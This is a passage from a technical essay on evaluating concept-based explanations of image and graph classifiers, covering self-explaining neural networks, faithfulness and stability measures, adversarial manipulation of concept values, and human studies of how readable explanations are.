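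In the example with 100 activations and ten concepts, this gives 0.1, as it should. Random concepts also score low, since 100 random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space cover about 5% of a weight vector on average. For the class "police van", Vielhaben and colleagues found five concepts, which they interpreted as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tires. Together these reached a completeness of about 0.5, the level at which the researchers had chosen to stop adding concepts. However, the score doesn't take the pictures into account, so a direction with a large weight counts in full even if the activations hardly vary along it.

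### How seven methods did on SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA. The last column gives the correlation between the explanation's ranking of the classes and the model's ranking.

| Method | Same top class | Misplaced probability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
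| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model. Even the sparse autoencoder's explanations put a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and they found that this rose to more than half on another network, VGG11. They partly blame finding each class's concepts only in pictures of that class. An explanation may then describe vans well but give unreliable scores for "van" when the picture shows a cat.

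The misplaced probability exaggerates the failure of some methods, because it depends on the scale of the importances. ICE nearly always picks the right class but gives it too little probability. Multiplying all its importances by a large constant would make its predictions more confident without changing the order of the classes, and probably remove much of the error. Kumar and Ahuja used TCAV scores as ICE's importances, but a TCAV score is a share of pictures and need not be on the right scale. ICE also has its own weights, taken from the model's last layer, as Kůr and colleagues describe. ConceptSHAP values have a similar problem, since they measure contributions to accuracy rather than to a class score.

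The rank correlations are harder to dismiss, because multiplying all the importances by the same positive number does not change them. Most of the methods can reproduce the model's top class but reveal little about which classes it ranks next. This may be enough for a user who only wants to know why the model predicted "police van", but not for one who wants to know what the model would confuse with a police van. SURF also applies only to the last layer, so it cannot assess ACE's concepts at the earlier layer where Ghorbani and colleagues found them.

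### Are the concepts in the picture?

A mapping can also recover the right prediction from concept scores that do not mean what their names suggest. This is a well-known problem in concept bottleneck models, which compute scores for named concepts and then predict the class from them. A score for "white belly" might also carry information about the bird's species, which researchers call leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful, because real sets of concepts are usually incomplete and a model restricted to them would be less accurate. That is a good reason to allow leakage in a classifier, but someone who reads only the concept names still misses part of what drives the prediction.

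Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, tested whether the concepts in such explanations match what people see. They built a concept bottleneck from a trained network, using concept vectors for 112 attributes of birds, and trained a new final layer to recognise 200 species. They proposed three measures:

- **Global importance** compares the final layer's weights for a concept across species with people's annotations of which species have it. The result lies between -1 and 1, and for "black eye colour" it was -0.63.
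- **Existence** is the share of the most important concepts that are present in the picture according to the annotations. For correctly classified pictures, the top concept was present 55% of the time, and on average 46% of the top five were.
- **Location** is how often the region that most activates a concept contains the centre of the relevant body part. When the region covered a twelfth of the picture, this happened for 13% of the top concepts.

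The location result is close to chance, since a randomly placed region of that size would contain a given point about 8% of the time. When Aysel and colleagues enlarged the region to half the picture, the result rose to 59%, compared with about 50% by chance.

The existence result is more ambiguous. Aysel and colleagues rank concepts by multiplying each concept's score in the picture by its weight for the predicted class. If both numbers are negative, the product is positive, so a concept can rank highly because it is absent. In one example, the top concept for an American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The model may have wrongly detected a white throat, or it may have correctly treated the lack of one as evidence for a redstart. The signs of the two numbers would show which happened, but an explanation that lists only concept names omits them.

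## Explicitness, faithfulness and stability in self-explaining networks

The explanation of the American redstart listed concept names but left out each concept's score and weight. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) reports both numbers and computes its prediction from them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed it in 2018 along with their three criteria. The design directly targets faithfulness and stability, while the third criterion, explicitness, depends much more on the reader.

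### From linear regression to a SENN

Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i x_i+\theta_0.$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can interpret this linear model. Its inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient shows how much its input raises or lowers the prediction, and the contributions add up. But a model with fixed coefficients is too simple for most image tasks, so they relax it in stages.

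Self-explaining networks extend linear regression by having a neural network compute the coefficients $\theta(x)$ from each input $x$. This makes the model about as powerful and as opaque as any deep network. With a single input and $\theta(x)=x$, for example, the output is $f(x)=\theta(x)x=x^2$. At $x=3$ the coefficient is 3, but the output rises at a rate of 6, because the coefficient rises along with the input. To keep the coefficients meaningful, $\theta(x)$ has to change slowly enough that the model behaves like linear regression near each input.

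The next step replaces pixels with concepts. A second network, the concept encoder, turns the input into a small number $k$ of concept values $h_i(x)$, each of which says how strongly a concept is present. The prediction is then

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

The coefficient $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance score of concept $i$. A classifier has a separate set of relevance scores for each class, and the explanation uses those of the predicted class. (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also allow other ways of combining the terms, provided that each term keeps its separate effect and raising it never lowers the output. Their experiments use a plain sum.)

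They define the explanation of a prediction as the set of pairs $\{(h_i(x),\theta_i(x))\}_{i=1}^{k}$. A reader needs both the concept value $h_i(x)$ and the relevance score $\theta_i(x)$, because their product is what the concept adds to the output. A concept with a value of 0.9 and a score of 2 adds 1.8, while one with a value of 0.1 and a score of 5 adds only 0.5.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

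$$\mathcal{L}_y+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta+\xi\,\mathcal{L}_h,\qquad \mathcal{L}_\theta=\big\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_h(x)\big\rVert.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalises wrong predictions, $\mathcal{L}_h$ concerns the concepts, and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ keeps the relevance scores steady. The matrix $J_h$ contains the rate at which each concept value changes with each pixel. $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ uses it to measure the difference between how the output changes and how it would change if the relevance scores stayed fixed. By the product rule, this difference is $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x)$. In the example with $x^2$, it is $6-3=3$. The penalty therefore discourages changes in $\theta$, especially for concepts with large values, although changes in several scores can cancel out. It does not limit how fast $h$ changes.

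On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at the highest setting, $\lambda=1$. A reproduction project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, reached 98.9% on MNIST but found that enforcing stability reduces accuracy more than the original paper reported.

### Fidelity, diversity and grounding

A network that learns its own concepts could learn useless ones, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for concepts. Fidelity means that the concept values preserve the relevant information in the input. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts can represent each input. Grounding means that people can immediately understand each concept.

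For fidelity, they train the concept encoder as an autoencoder. A decoder reconstructs the image from the concept values alone, and $\mathcal{L}_h$ measures the reconstruction error. This differs from completeness, which is whether the concept values are enough to recover the prediction. Reconstructing a handwritten 7 requires its slant and thickness, which may have nothing to do with its being a 7. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post that proposes a modified SENN, objects that an autoencoder may encode such irrelevant detail in its concepts.

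Diversity comes from sparsity, which pushes the network to activate few concepts per image. The paper is a little unclear about how sparsity enters the training. Its formula has no separate sparsity term, and its appendix calls $\xi$ the sparsity strength, although $\xi$ multiplies the reconstruction error in the formula. The reproduction project's code weights sparsity and reconstruction error separately. Sparsity does not ensure that concepts differ in a way people would notice. For example, one concept could respond to half of the 7s and another to the rest, and each image would still activate only one of them.

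No loss term enforces grounding. After training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola represent each concept by the few training images with the highest value of $h_i$, which they call its prototypes. They also suggest generating artificial images that activate only one concept, or showing the encoder's learned filters, but did not try either. Displaying examples lets a reader look for a concept's meaning, but doesn't make the network learn meaningful concepts.

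The modified network in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* first encodes style, such as the rotation of a digit, and then learns concepts for what remains. To test grounding, the post adds random noise to the concept values and decodes the result. The modified network's images stayed more recognisable than the original SENN's, which is evidence that nearby concept values represent similar images. The result is weaker evidence that people can tell what any one concept means, since the experiment changed all the values together and did not test whether people understood them.

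### What explicitness asks for

Explicitness requires explanations to be "immediate and understandable". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not say how the two words differ, but the requirements are separate. An explanation is immediate if readers can take it in without looking anything up or working anything out, and understandable if they end up with a correct idea of what it means. A table of 100 named concepts with their values might be understandable to a reader with time to study it, but it is not immediate. A short label such as "texture B" is quick to read, but readers cannot learn from it what the concept is.

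Their main example shows a SENN's relevance scores and prototype grids beside heat maps from several older methods for the two handwritten digits with a diagonal stroke. Concept 3, illustrated by the grid of 7s and interpreted as diagonal strokes, strongly supported both predictions. Concept 4 is illustrated by the stylised 2s.

To conclude from this display that the diagonal stroke supports the prediction, a reader has to find the concept with the high score, look up its grid, guess what the images have in common and then look for that feature in the new digit. That is a lot of work for an explanation that is supposed to be immediate. The reader could also guess wrong, because sevens have a horizontal bar at the top as well as a diagonal stroke, and someone who sees the grid without commentary might take the concept to be "sevens". They would then think the score of Concept 3 meant that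 the digit looks like a 7, which would be a strange reason for predicting any other digit.

The example was also easy, because the images are simple and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately used few concepts, which forced the network to group digits into broad types. They got less specific concepts from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where dominant colours and patterns such as stripes characterised the grids. The network mistook one deer for a ship, and they took the explanation to suggest that the blue background had counted against "deer". If so, the explanation revealed a weakness in the network, but a reader would have to recognise "blue background" in a grid of assorted photographs to see it.

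The researchers who built the network made all of these readings themselves. They state that they assess explicitness qualitatively and faithfulness and stability numerically, and they ran no study with people. Researchers who have built a network know what its grids are for and what a sensible concept would look like, so they are poor stand-ins for a new reader. The reproduction project was much less favourable, concluding that the model "rarely generates good explanations". Without an agreed test, it is hard to say which conclusion is right.

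Later designs have tried to shorten the explanation. In *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, 2024), each feature counts for a class, counts against it or is neutral, and a class has only about five features on average. Readers no longer have to interpret a relevance score such as 2.7, although the features still need a meaning.

### Faithfulness: switching off one concept at a time

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set each concept's coefficient $\theta_i$ to zero in turn and measure how much the probability of the predicted class drops. They then calculate the correlation between these drops and the relevance scores. Removing a concept from a SENN is easy because the concept's whole contribution is one term in a sum. But with ACE, researchers have to cover part of the photograph, which may affect the network's output for other reasons.

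They compared a SENN that used raw inputs as its concepts with LIME and SHAP, two general methods for scoring the importance of inputs, on several tables of data, and ran the test on digits with learned concepts too. How to read such a correlation depends on what counts as the score. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has three concepts and turns the sum of their contributions, 3.3, into a probability of 96.4% with the usual logistic function:

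| Concept value $h_i$ | Relevance score $\theta_i$ | Contribution $\theta_i h_i$ | Drop in probability when $\theta_i=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 5.6 points |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 17.9 points |

The drops have a correlation of $-0.96$ with the relevance scores and $0.99$ with the contributions. The negative correlation makes the explanation look very poor only because the relevance score alone doesn't measure how much a concept contributed to this prediction. Nothing is wrong with the model or the pairs $(h_i,\theta_i)$.

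Even a good correlation would not show whether the concepts themselves distinguish the digits, because the test covers only the final sum. The network that computes $\theta(x)$ sees the whole image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave it most of the model's capacity. Setting $\theta_4$ to zero removes the term for Concept 4, but the relevance score of Concept 3 may still depend on the same strokes. In the extreme case, the concept values could be almost the same for every digit, and only the relevance scores would tell the digits apart. Switching off a concept would still change the output by exactly the amount that the explanation implies. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ makes this harder but does not rule it out, since the scores could be flat around each training image and change sharply in between.

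### Stability: how far the scores move

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrate a lack of stability with a digit to which they added a little random noise. The network's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the heat maps of several methods changed considerably. To measure this, they search the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the worst case:

$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert\theta(x)-\theta(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert}.$$

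If the relevance scores change by 0.5 while the concept values change by 0.1, the ratio is 5. A lower ratio means a more stable explanation. For methods that explain raw inputs, the denominator is the change in the input. For data in which tiny changes make no sense, such as a person's number of previous arrests, the search is limited to real examples that lie close together.

The SENN had much lower ratios than the other methods on every dataset they compared. They could search more thoroughly for the SENN's worst case because they could follow gradients to it. For the other methods they used a general optimiser limited to 200 inputs, or 40 for LIME. A weaker search tends to miss the worst case, so the other methods may be even less stable than they appeared. Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues later used a SENN and a neural additive model, which adds up a separate function of each input, to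 predict how long patients or other subjects would survive. They found that the SENN gave more stable explanations, but the additive model coped better with uninformative inputs.

However, the ratio depends on the scale of the concept values. Multiplying every concept value by 10 and dividing every relevance score by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged. But in the example above, the scores would then move by 0.05 and the concept values by 1, so the ratio would fall from 5 to 0.05. This makes ratios hard to compare between networks with learned concepts, though it is not a problem when the concepts are the raw inputs, as in the tests on tables of data.

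The denominator creates a more serious problem. If the relevance scores move by 0.5 and the concept values move by 10 instead of 0.1, the ratio falls from 5 to 0.05. The explanation then counts as a hundred times more stable, even though it has changed far more, since the reader sees the concept values too.

### Moving the concepts instead

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, turned this gap into an attack. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, took an image of a 9 and searched for a small change that would give it the concept values of a 2 without changing the prediction. No pixel could change by more than 0.3. (If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for these digits, that is a visible change, though the digit remains legible.)

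After the alteration, the network still predicted 9, but its concept values resembled those of a 2, and the relevance scores hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered image was typically closer in concept values to an image of another digit than an unaltered image was to its nearest neighbour of the same digit. The concepts, which were meant to give the explanation its meaning, could therefore be replaced while the relevance scores stayed stable.

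Zheng and colleagues expected the relevance scores to respond as if the network had seen a 2, and were puzzled that they did not. But under the model's formula, if a 9 and a 2 have nearly the same concept values and still receive different predictions, most of the difference must come from the relevance scores. So, at least for the altered images, $\theta(x)$ distinguishes the digits and the concepts contribute little, which is close to the extreme case described above.

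They also attacked PrototypeDL, an earlier network that compares an image with learned prototypes. Its concept values are the distances to 15 prototypes. Its coefficients are the same for every input, so the numerator of the stability ratio is always zero, which is a perfect score. The table shows the nearest prototype for five digits before and after the attack. The network classified every altered digit correctly.

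| Digit | Nearest prototype before (distance) | Nearest prototype after (distance) | Nearest correct prototype after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (0.23) | 0 (0.94) | 1.12 |
| 3 | 3 (0.28) | 2 (0.58) | 0.73 |
| 5 | 5 (0.14) | 0 (0.51) | 0.78 |
| 7 | 7 (0.35) | 7 (0.95) | 0.95 |
| 8 | 8 (0.47) | 0 (0.76) | 0.91 |

A reader of the first explanation would conclude that the network classified the image as a 2 because it looks most like a 0. The network can reach the right answer because its last layer weighs all 15 distances, but a reader naturally looks at the smallest. Even the 7, whose nearest prototype was still correct, was almost three times as far from it as before.

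Stable coefficients are thus not enough for a stable explanation. For a change in the input of size $\lVert\Delta x\rVert$,

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta x\rVert}=\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert}\cdot\frac{\lVert\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert\Delta x\rVert},$$

and the original measure covers only the first factor on the right. Zheng and colleagues suggest limiting the second factor as well, or training the concept encoder on images altered by their own attack. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* likewise wants the concept encoder to be stable for similar inputs of the same class.

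It is fair to hold Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network to a worst-case measure because they chose one themselves, even if nobody attacks explanations of handwritten digits and random noise is unlikely to find the changes that a deliberate search finds. Later designs also have this weakness. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated the prototypes of newer part-prototype networks and planted hidden triggers in the networks. They warn that convincing pictures can give users a false sense of security.

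### Faithful by design?

A network that predicts from its own explanation is not necessarily faithful. Most later tests of this used graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A self-explainable graph neural network highlights part of the graph as the reason for its prediction.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, compared the parts of a graph highlighted as explanations with random parts of the same size. One prototype-based network classified every graph in an artificial dataset correctly, but removing its explanation made the prediction wrong for only 1% of graphs, while removing a random part did so for 50%. The same design did much better on chemical compounds, where keeping only the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct in 7% of cases, compared with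 20% for a random part. Some other results would have looked excellent on their own but were no better than those for random parts.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such networks may be faithful to their prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate the prototypes into nodes and edges. A SENN has the same problem. Its pairs of numbers describe the final sum exactly, but readers see a grid of images, and nothing guarantees that the grid represents the concept value exactly.

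Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*, describe a worse failure in networks where one component selects part of the graph and another predicts the class from that part alone. In their example, every graph has some red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node, and the task is to say whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The selecting component can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on only the violet node for "yes" or the green one for "no". The predictions are perfect, but the explanation is always a node that appears in every graph and is irrelevant to the task, which the network uses as a code for its answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several existing designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way.

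They then trained networks to do this on purpose, using background pixels to explain digits and punctuation to explain the sentiment of sentences, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. This let them test faithfulness measures on explanations known to be false. In the red-and-blue task, a common measure that deletes random edges rejected between 0% and 11% of the false explanations, depending on the network. Deleting edges cannot expose these explanations as false because it never changes how many nodes are red or blue.

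Their own measure, the extension sufficiency test, keeps the explanation and adds back different portions of the rest of the graph. If any of these changes the prediction, the test rejects the explanation. For a graph with more red nodes than blue, restoring the green node together with only the blue nodes would change the prediction. With 50 attempts per graph, the test caught about half of the false explanations in this task, and more attempts raised this to about 65%. It can reject a faithful explanation if the partial graphs differ too much from the training data. It also does not detect padding, and it rejected none of the explanations from a network that returned whole sentences.

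False explanations also appeared without manipulation. One network trained in the normal way classified 87% of digits correctly but highlighted the background. The test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. Another network, with 95% accuracy, highlighted the digits, and the test rejected only 2% of its explanations. Faithfulness therefore has to be checked for each trained self-explainable network.

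Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to give explanations that closely matched what people expect while the predictions relied on other features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged explicitness by looking at the explanations. An explanation that looks sensible may be explicit, but its appearance is no evidence that it shows the features the network used.

Explanations can also be unfaithful without a code of this kind. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks the smallest explanation that is enough to determine the class has zero faithfulness. For example, if a molecule belongs to a class because it contains a certain ring, and it has two such rings, showing one is enough to justify the class. But removing that ring doesn't change the class, because the other remains.

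### What a test of explicitness would measure

Studies of other kinds of explanation show how to test explicitness with people. Reading time is the obvious measure of "immediate". In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people as they used written rules about the meals or medicines that suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions. Each additional concept defined in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. People took about 8 seconds longer for meals and 13 seconds longer for medicines when a concept was named and defined separately than when its definition was written out wherever it was needed.

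Lage and colleagues found that people took longer to respond when concepts were defined separately, the opposite of what they had expected. None of the changes they made to the explanations significantly affected accuracy, so a study that did not measure response time would have missed these effects. A SENN also defines its concepts separately, in grids of pictures that the reader has to consult. The delay might be smaller here because readers look at pictures instead of reading rules.

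Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations much closer in form to a SENN's, in which named concepts with positive or negative weights add up to a score for each class. They divided 125 participants on Mechanical Turk among four groups. Three groups saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and had to mark which ones were present in an image:

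| Concepts shown | Median time per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 2.2 s |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 1.7 s |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 1.4 s |

The last column, calculated from the medians, shows that people hurried as the list grew, and they also missed more. This supports the requirement that a SENN use few concepts, though Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not say how few. The remaining group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts and took only 11.6 seconds. Its time can't be fairly compared with the others' as a measure of reading speed, because this group had no concepts to mark.

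Testing whether an explanation is "understandable" requires checking whether people can restate it correctly. They could say which concepts counted for the prediction, which counted against it and what each concept shows. The contributions $\theta_i h_i$ give the correct answers to the first two questions. There is no comparable reference answer for what a concept means, so participants should also pick out new images that activate it. Otherwise someone could repeat the label "diagonal stroke" without knowing which images activate that concept. In the matching task for *ConEx*, participants could choose up to three candidate concepts or none. The same options would be useful here because they distinguish uncertainty from a wrong belief.

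Asking people whether they understood is not enough. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) used a questionnaire about explanations in a skin disease task. A group that received no explanations scored 0.74, as high as some groups that could see and correct the model's concepts.

A researcher could compare display formats by showing different groups the same SENN explanation as prototype grids, short names or both, and asking people to restate it after five seconds and again after a minute. Suppose 75% of the people who see names answer correctly at both times, while those who see grids go from 50% to 90%. Names would then be more immediate and grids more understandable, a difference that a single score for explicitness would hide. The study would also need a group that sees grids from the wrong concepts. If this group described its explanations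 as confidently as the others and rated them as clear, the ratings would be weak evidence that anyone had understood the network.

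## How the criteria differ and where they conflict

Meaningfulness and coherency apply to a concept's examples, importance applies to the link between a concept and the model's predictions, and explicitness applies to the finished explanation. People therefore have to judge whether the examples make sense and look alike, but a researcher can test importance on the model itself without asking anyone what the concept means.

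| Criterion | What it judges | Who or what can judge it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningfulness | Single examples, and the meaning people give the group | Several people | People recognise nothing, or each sees something different |
| Coherency | A concept's examples, compared with each other and with those of other concepts | People, with labels or activations as a substitute | The examples differ, or two concepts look the same |
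| Importance | The concept's effect on predictions | The model | Predictions stay the same without the concept |
| Explicitness | The explanation as delivered | Its intended readers | Readers take too long or draw the wrong conclusion |

Labelled pictures can partly replace people in judging coherency. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes purity, which measures whether the patches most similar to a prototype all show the same labelled part. The part-prototype network PIP-Net reached a purity of up to 93% on bird photographs. Inverse purity measures whether all the patches of one thing are in the same cluster. ACE's three ocean concepts could each have high purity, but the ocean as a whole would have low inverse purity. Both measures depend on the labels, so a prototype that consistently shows one colour may score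 badly because nobody labelled colours.

### An explanation of a zebra classifier

Suppose an explanation of a network's "zebra" predictions shows stripes, which meet every criterion, and three other concepts:

- **Speckle.** The patches show a fine grey-brown speckle. They look alike, and the network misses many zebras when researchers remove them. But people variously call them dust, blurred fur and camera noise, so the concept fails meaningfulness.
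- **Animal parts.** The patches show a hoof, an ear, a nostril and the tip of a tail. People recognise each one and agree on a name for the group, and the network cannot recognise a zebra without any of them. But the patches do not look alike, so the concept fails coherency.
- **Sky.** Everyone recognises the blue patches and they all look alike, but removing them changes no predictions. The concept fails importance.

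Now suppose the researchers keep only good concepts but deliver them as sixty rows such as "c17: 0.4182", with the pictures in a separate file. Each concept still meets the other three criteria, but the explanation fails explicitness. (The speckle would also make an explanation less explicit, because readers could not understand that part of it.)

Fixing a concept's lack of coherency can create concepts that fail the importance criterion. Splitting "animal parts" into ears, hooves, nostrils and tails would make each concept coherent. But if the network needs some animal part and no particular one, none of the new concepts is necessary, so each fails importance as Ghorbani and colleagues define it.

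### Does meaningfulness require coherency?

Neither meaningfulness nor coherency implies the other. For example, a concept might consist of pictures of an armchair, a bar stool, a beanbag, a saddle and a tree stump with someone resting on it. The concept is meaningful because each picture makes sense on its own and most people would say that the group shows things to sit on. But it isn't coherent, because the objects have the same use but don't look alike. The speckle is coherent because its patches look alike, but they have no agreed meaning.

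Ghorbani and colleagues require examples to be "perceptually similar", so the seats do not meet this requirement just by having the same function. If a shared function were enough, almost any group with an agreed name would count as alike, and this part of coherency would add little to meaningfulness.

ACE's intruder test is less strict than its definition of coherency, because people were asked to find the image that was "conceptually different from the rest". If they were shown five seats that look different from each other and a lamp, they would choose the lamp, so the seats would pass the test even though the definition requires them to look alike. ACE's patches probably do look alike, given how it groups them, but a direct test would have to tell people to judge by appearance alone.

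The difference between meaningfulness and coherency matters if networks learn categories whose members look different. A network that classifies rooms might treat any kind of seat as evidence for "waiting room". A method that requires coherency would then split the concept by appearance or discard it, even though people would understand it immediately.

### What explicitness adds to meaningful concepts

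Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's grounding requirement is that people can immediately understand each concept. Explicitness is closely related but applies to the whole explanation, which can be unreadable even when each concept in it is understandable, as with the sixty rows of zebra scores.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) separates these demands in a longer list of twelve properties of a good explanation, called the Co-12. It uses them to sort the tests in 361 papers from twelve computer science conferences. The last column of the table gives the closest criterion discussed so far.

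| Co-12 property | What it asks | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match what the model does? | Faithfulness |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Completeness |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | None |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Stability |
| Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this outcome from others? | None |
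| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the units of the explanation? | Meaningfulness, coherency |
| Compactness | How long is it? | Explicitness |
| Composition | How is it presented and organised? | Explicitness |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? | None |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs and expertise? | None |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already believe? | None |
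| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? | None |

Nauta and Seifert's list has no separate row for importance because importance is a property of a concept rather than of an explanation. They also merge meaningfulness with coherency by placing both ACE's naming test and its intruder test under covariate complexity.

In these terms, explicitness requires understandable concepts and adds compactness and composition. Compactness alone does not make an explanation easy to understand. Nauta and Seifert imagine a classifier that detects whether a picture contains "a sun or a dog". A single prototype for both would be as compact as possible, but two prototypes would be easier to understand. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) likewise treats compactness as mainly a matter of mental workload and recommends measuring comprehension by how correctly and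 quickly people understand.

Presentation can also affect whether a concept seems meaningful. ProtoPNet, an early part-prototype network, shows each prototype as a single patch, which people can find hard to interpret, while PIP-Net shows several patches per prototype. A concept may therefore fail a naming test because of how researchers displayed it, so they should try another display before discarding it.

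### How filtering can hide what matters

Even if every concept in an explanation is good, the set may be incomplete, as when Yeh and colleagues' participants agreed on concepts that left out two of the five relevant shapes. Selecting concepts for how well people understand them can cause such gaps:

1. A concept explanation should show the patterns that the model's predictions depend on.
2. Some of these patterns have no meaning for people, or do not look alike to them.
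3. The method discards concepts that fail meaningfulness or coherency.
4. The explanation therefore omits patterns that the predictions depend on, and readers cannot tell from the remaining concepts that anything is missing.

The third premise fits the ideal version of ACE better than the real one. Ghorbani and colleagues write that, for perfect results, a person would go through all the segments, group similar ones and remove any that are meaningless or dissimilar. ACE itself removes outliers and rare clusters automatically. Both versions filter before calculating importance, so a person following the ideal procedure would discard the speckle without learning that the network needs it. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, criticise ACE for losing information when it rejects outliers.

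Filtering has a different effect when it changes the model. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that ProtoPNet's developers proposed removing, after training, the prototypes that focus on the background. The network can then no longer use these prototypes, so leaving them out of the explanation doesn't hide any part of how it works. Removing them may lower accuracy.

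The best evidence here for the second premise comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They took pictures that a network classified confidently and searched each for a minimal set of pixels $S$ that kept the network's confidence in class $c$ at 99% or more with everything else masked ($f_c(x_S)\geq 0.99$). For CIFAR10, these sets averaged less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels, and looked like nonsense to people. The networks classified pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels as accurately as full ones, and were on average slightly more confident. New networks trained only on the reduced pictures also lost little accuracy on reduced test pictures.

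These results show that a few meaningless pixels are sufficient for classification, but not that the network relies on them when it sees the whole picture. The new networks may also have succeeded because the positions of the pixels reveal the class, since Carter and colleagues chose the pixels using the original network's prediction. Nauta and Seifert mention this kind of leak as a known problem with masking. The patterns were also largely specific to one network, which classified its own reduced pictures with 94.8% accuracy, while a separately trained network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them. Because the pixels come from individual pictures, they may not recur often enough to form a concept.

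The premise is still plausible. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that what is similar for the network may not be similar for people. Ordinary training also does not reward a network for using patterns that people can name. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) cites research concluding that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and that some of the non-human ones predict classes reliably.

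Concepts that people understand easily are not necessarily more influential. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) measured how interpretable sparse autoencoders were and how much selecting particular features improved their ability to steer a model's behaviour. The rank correlation between the two was about $-0.07$ on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The study compared whole autoencoders, so it does not show which features within one matter most. But if meaningfulness and importance were also unrelated among individual concepts, discarding the least meaningful third of concepts would also discard about a third of the important ones.

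Some of the discarded concepts might only be unfamiliar. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes research in which chess experts could understand new concepts taken from a machine, but struggled to learn those that conflicted strongly with accepted ideas about good play. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes concepts that people cannot represent at all from those they were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. A quick naming test would reject both kinds, although people could be taught to use the unfamiliar ones. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the concepts people cannot represent "alien concepts" and argues that interpretability research depends on the conjecture that few or none of them are vital to a model's behaviour.

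### Reporting what remains unexplained

One could reply that an explanation must be understandable to explain anything. Nauta and colleagues include this in their definition, which requires an explanation to present aspects of the model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour "in human-understandable terms". On this view, showing people the speckle would only add clutter.

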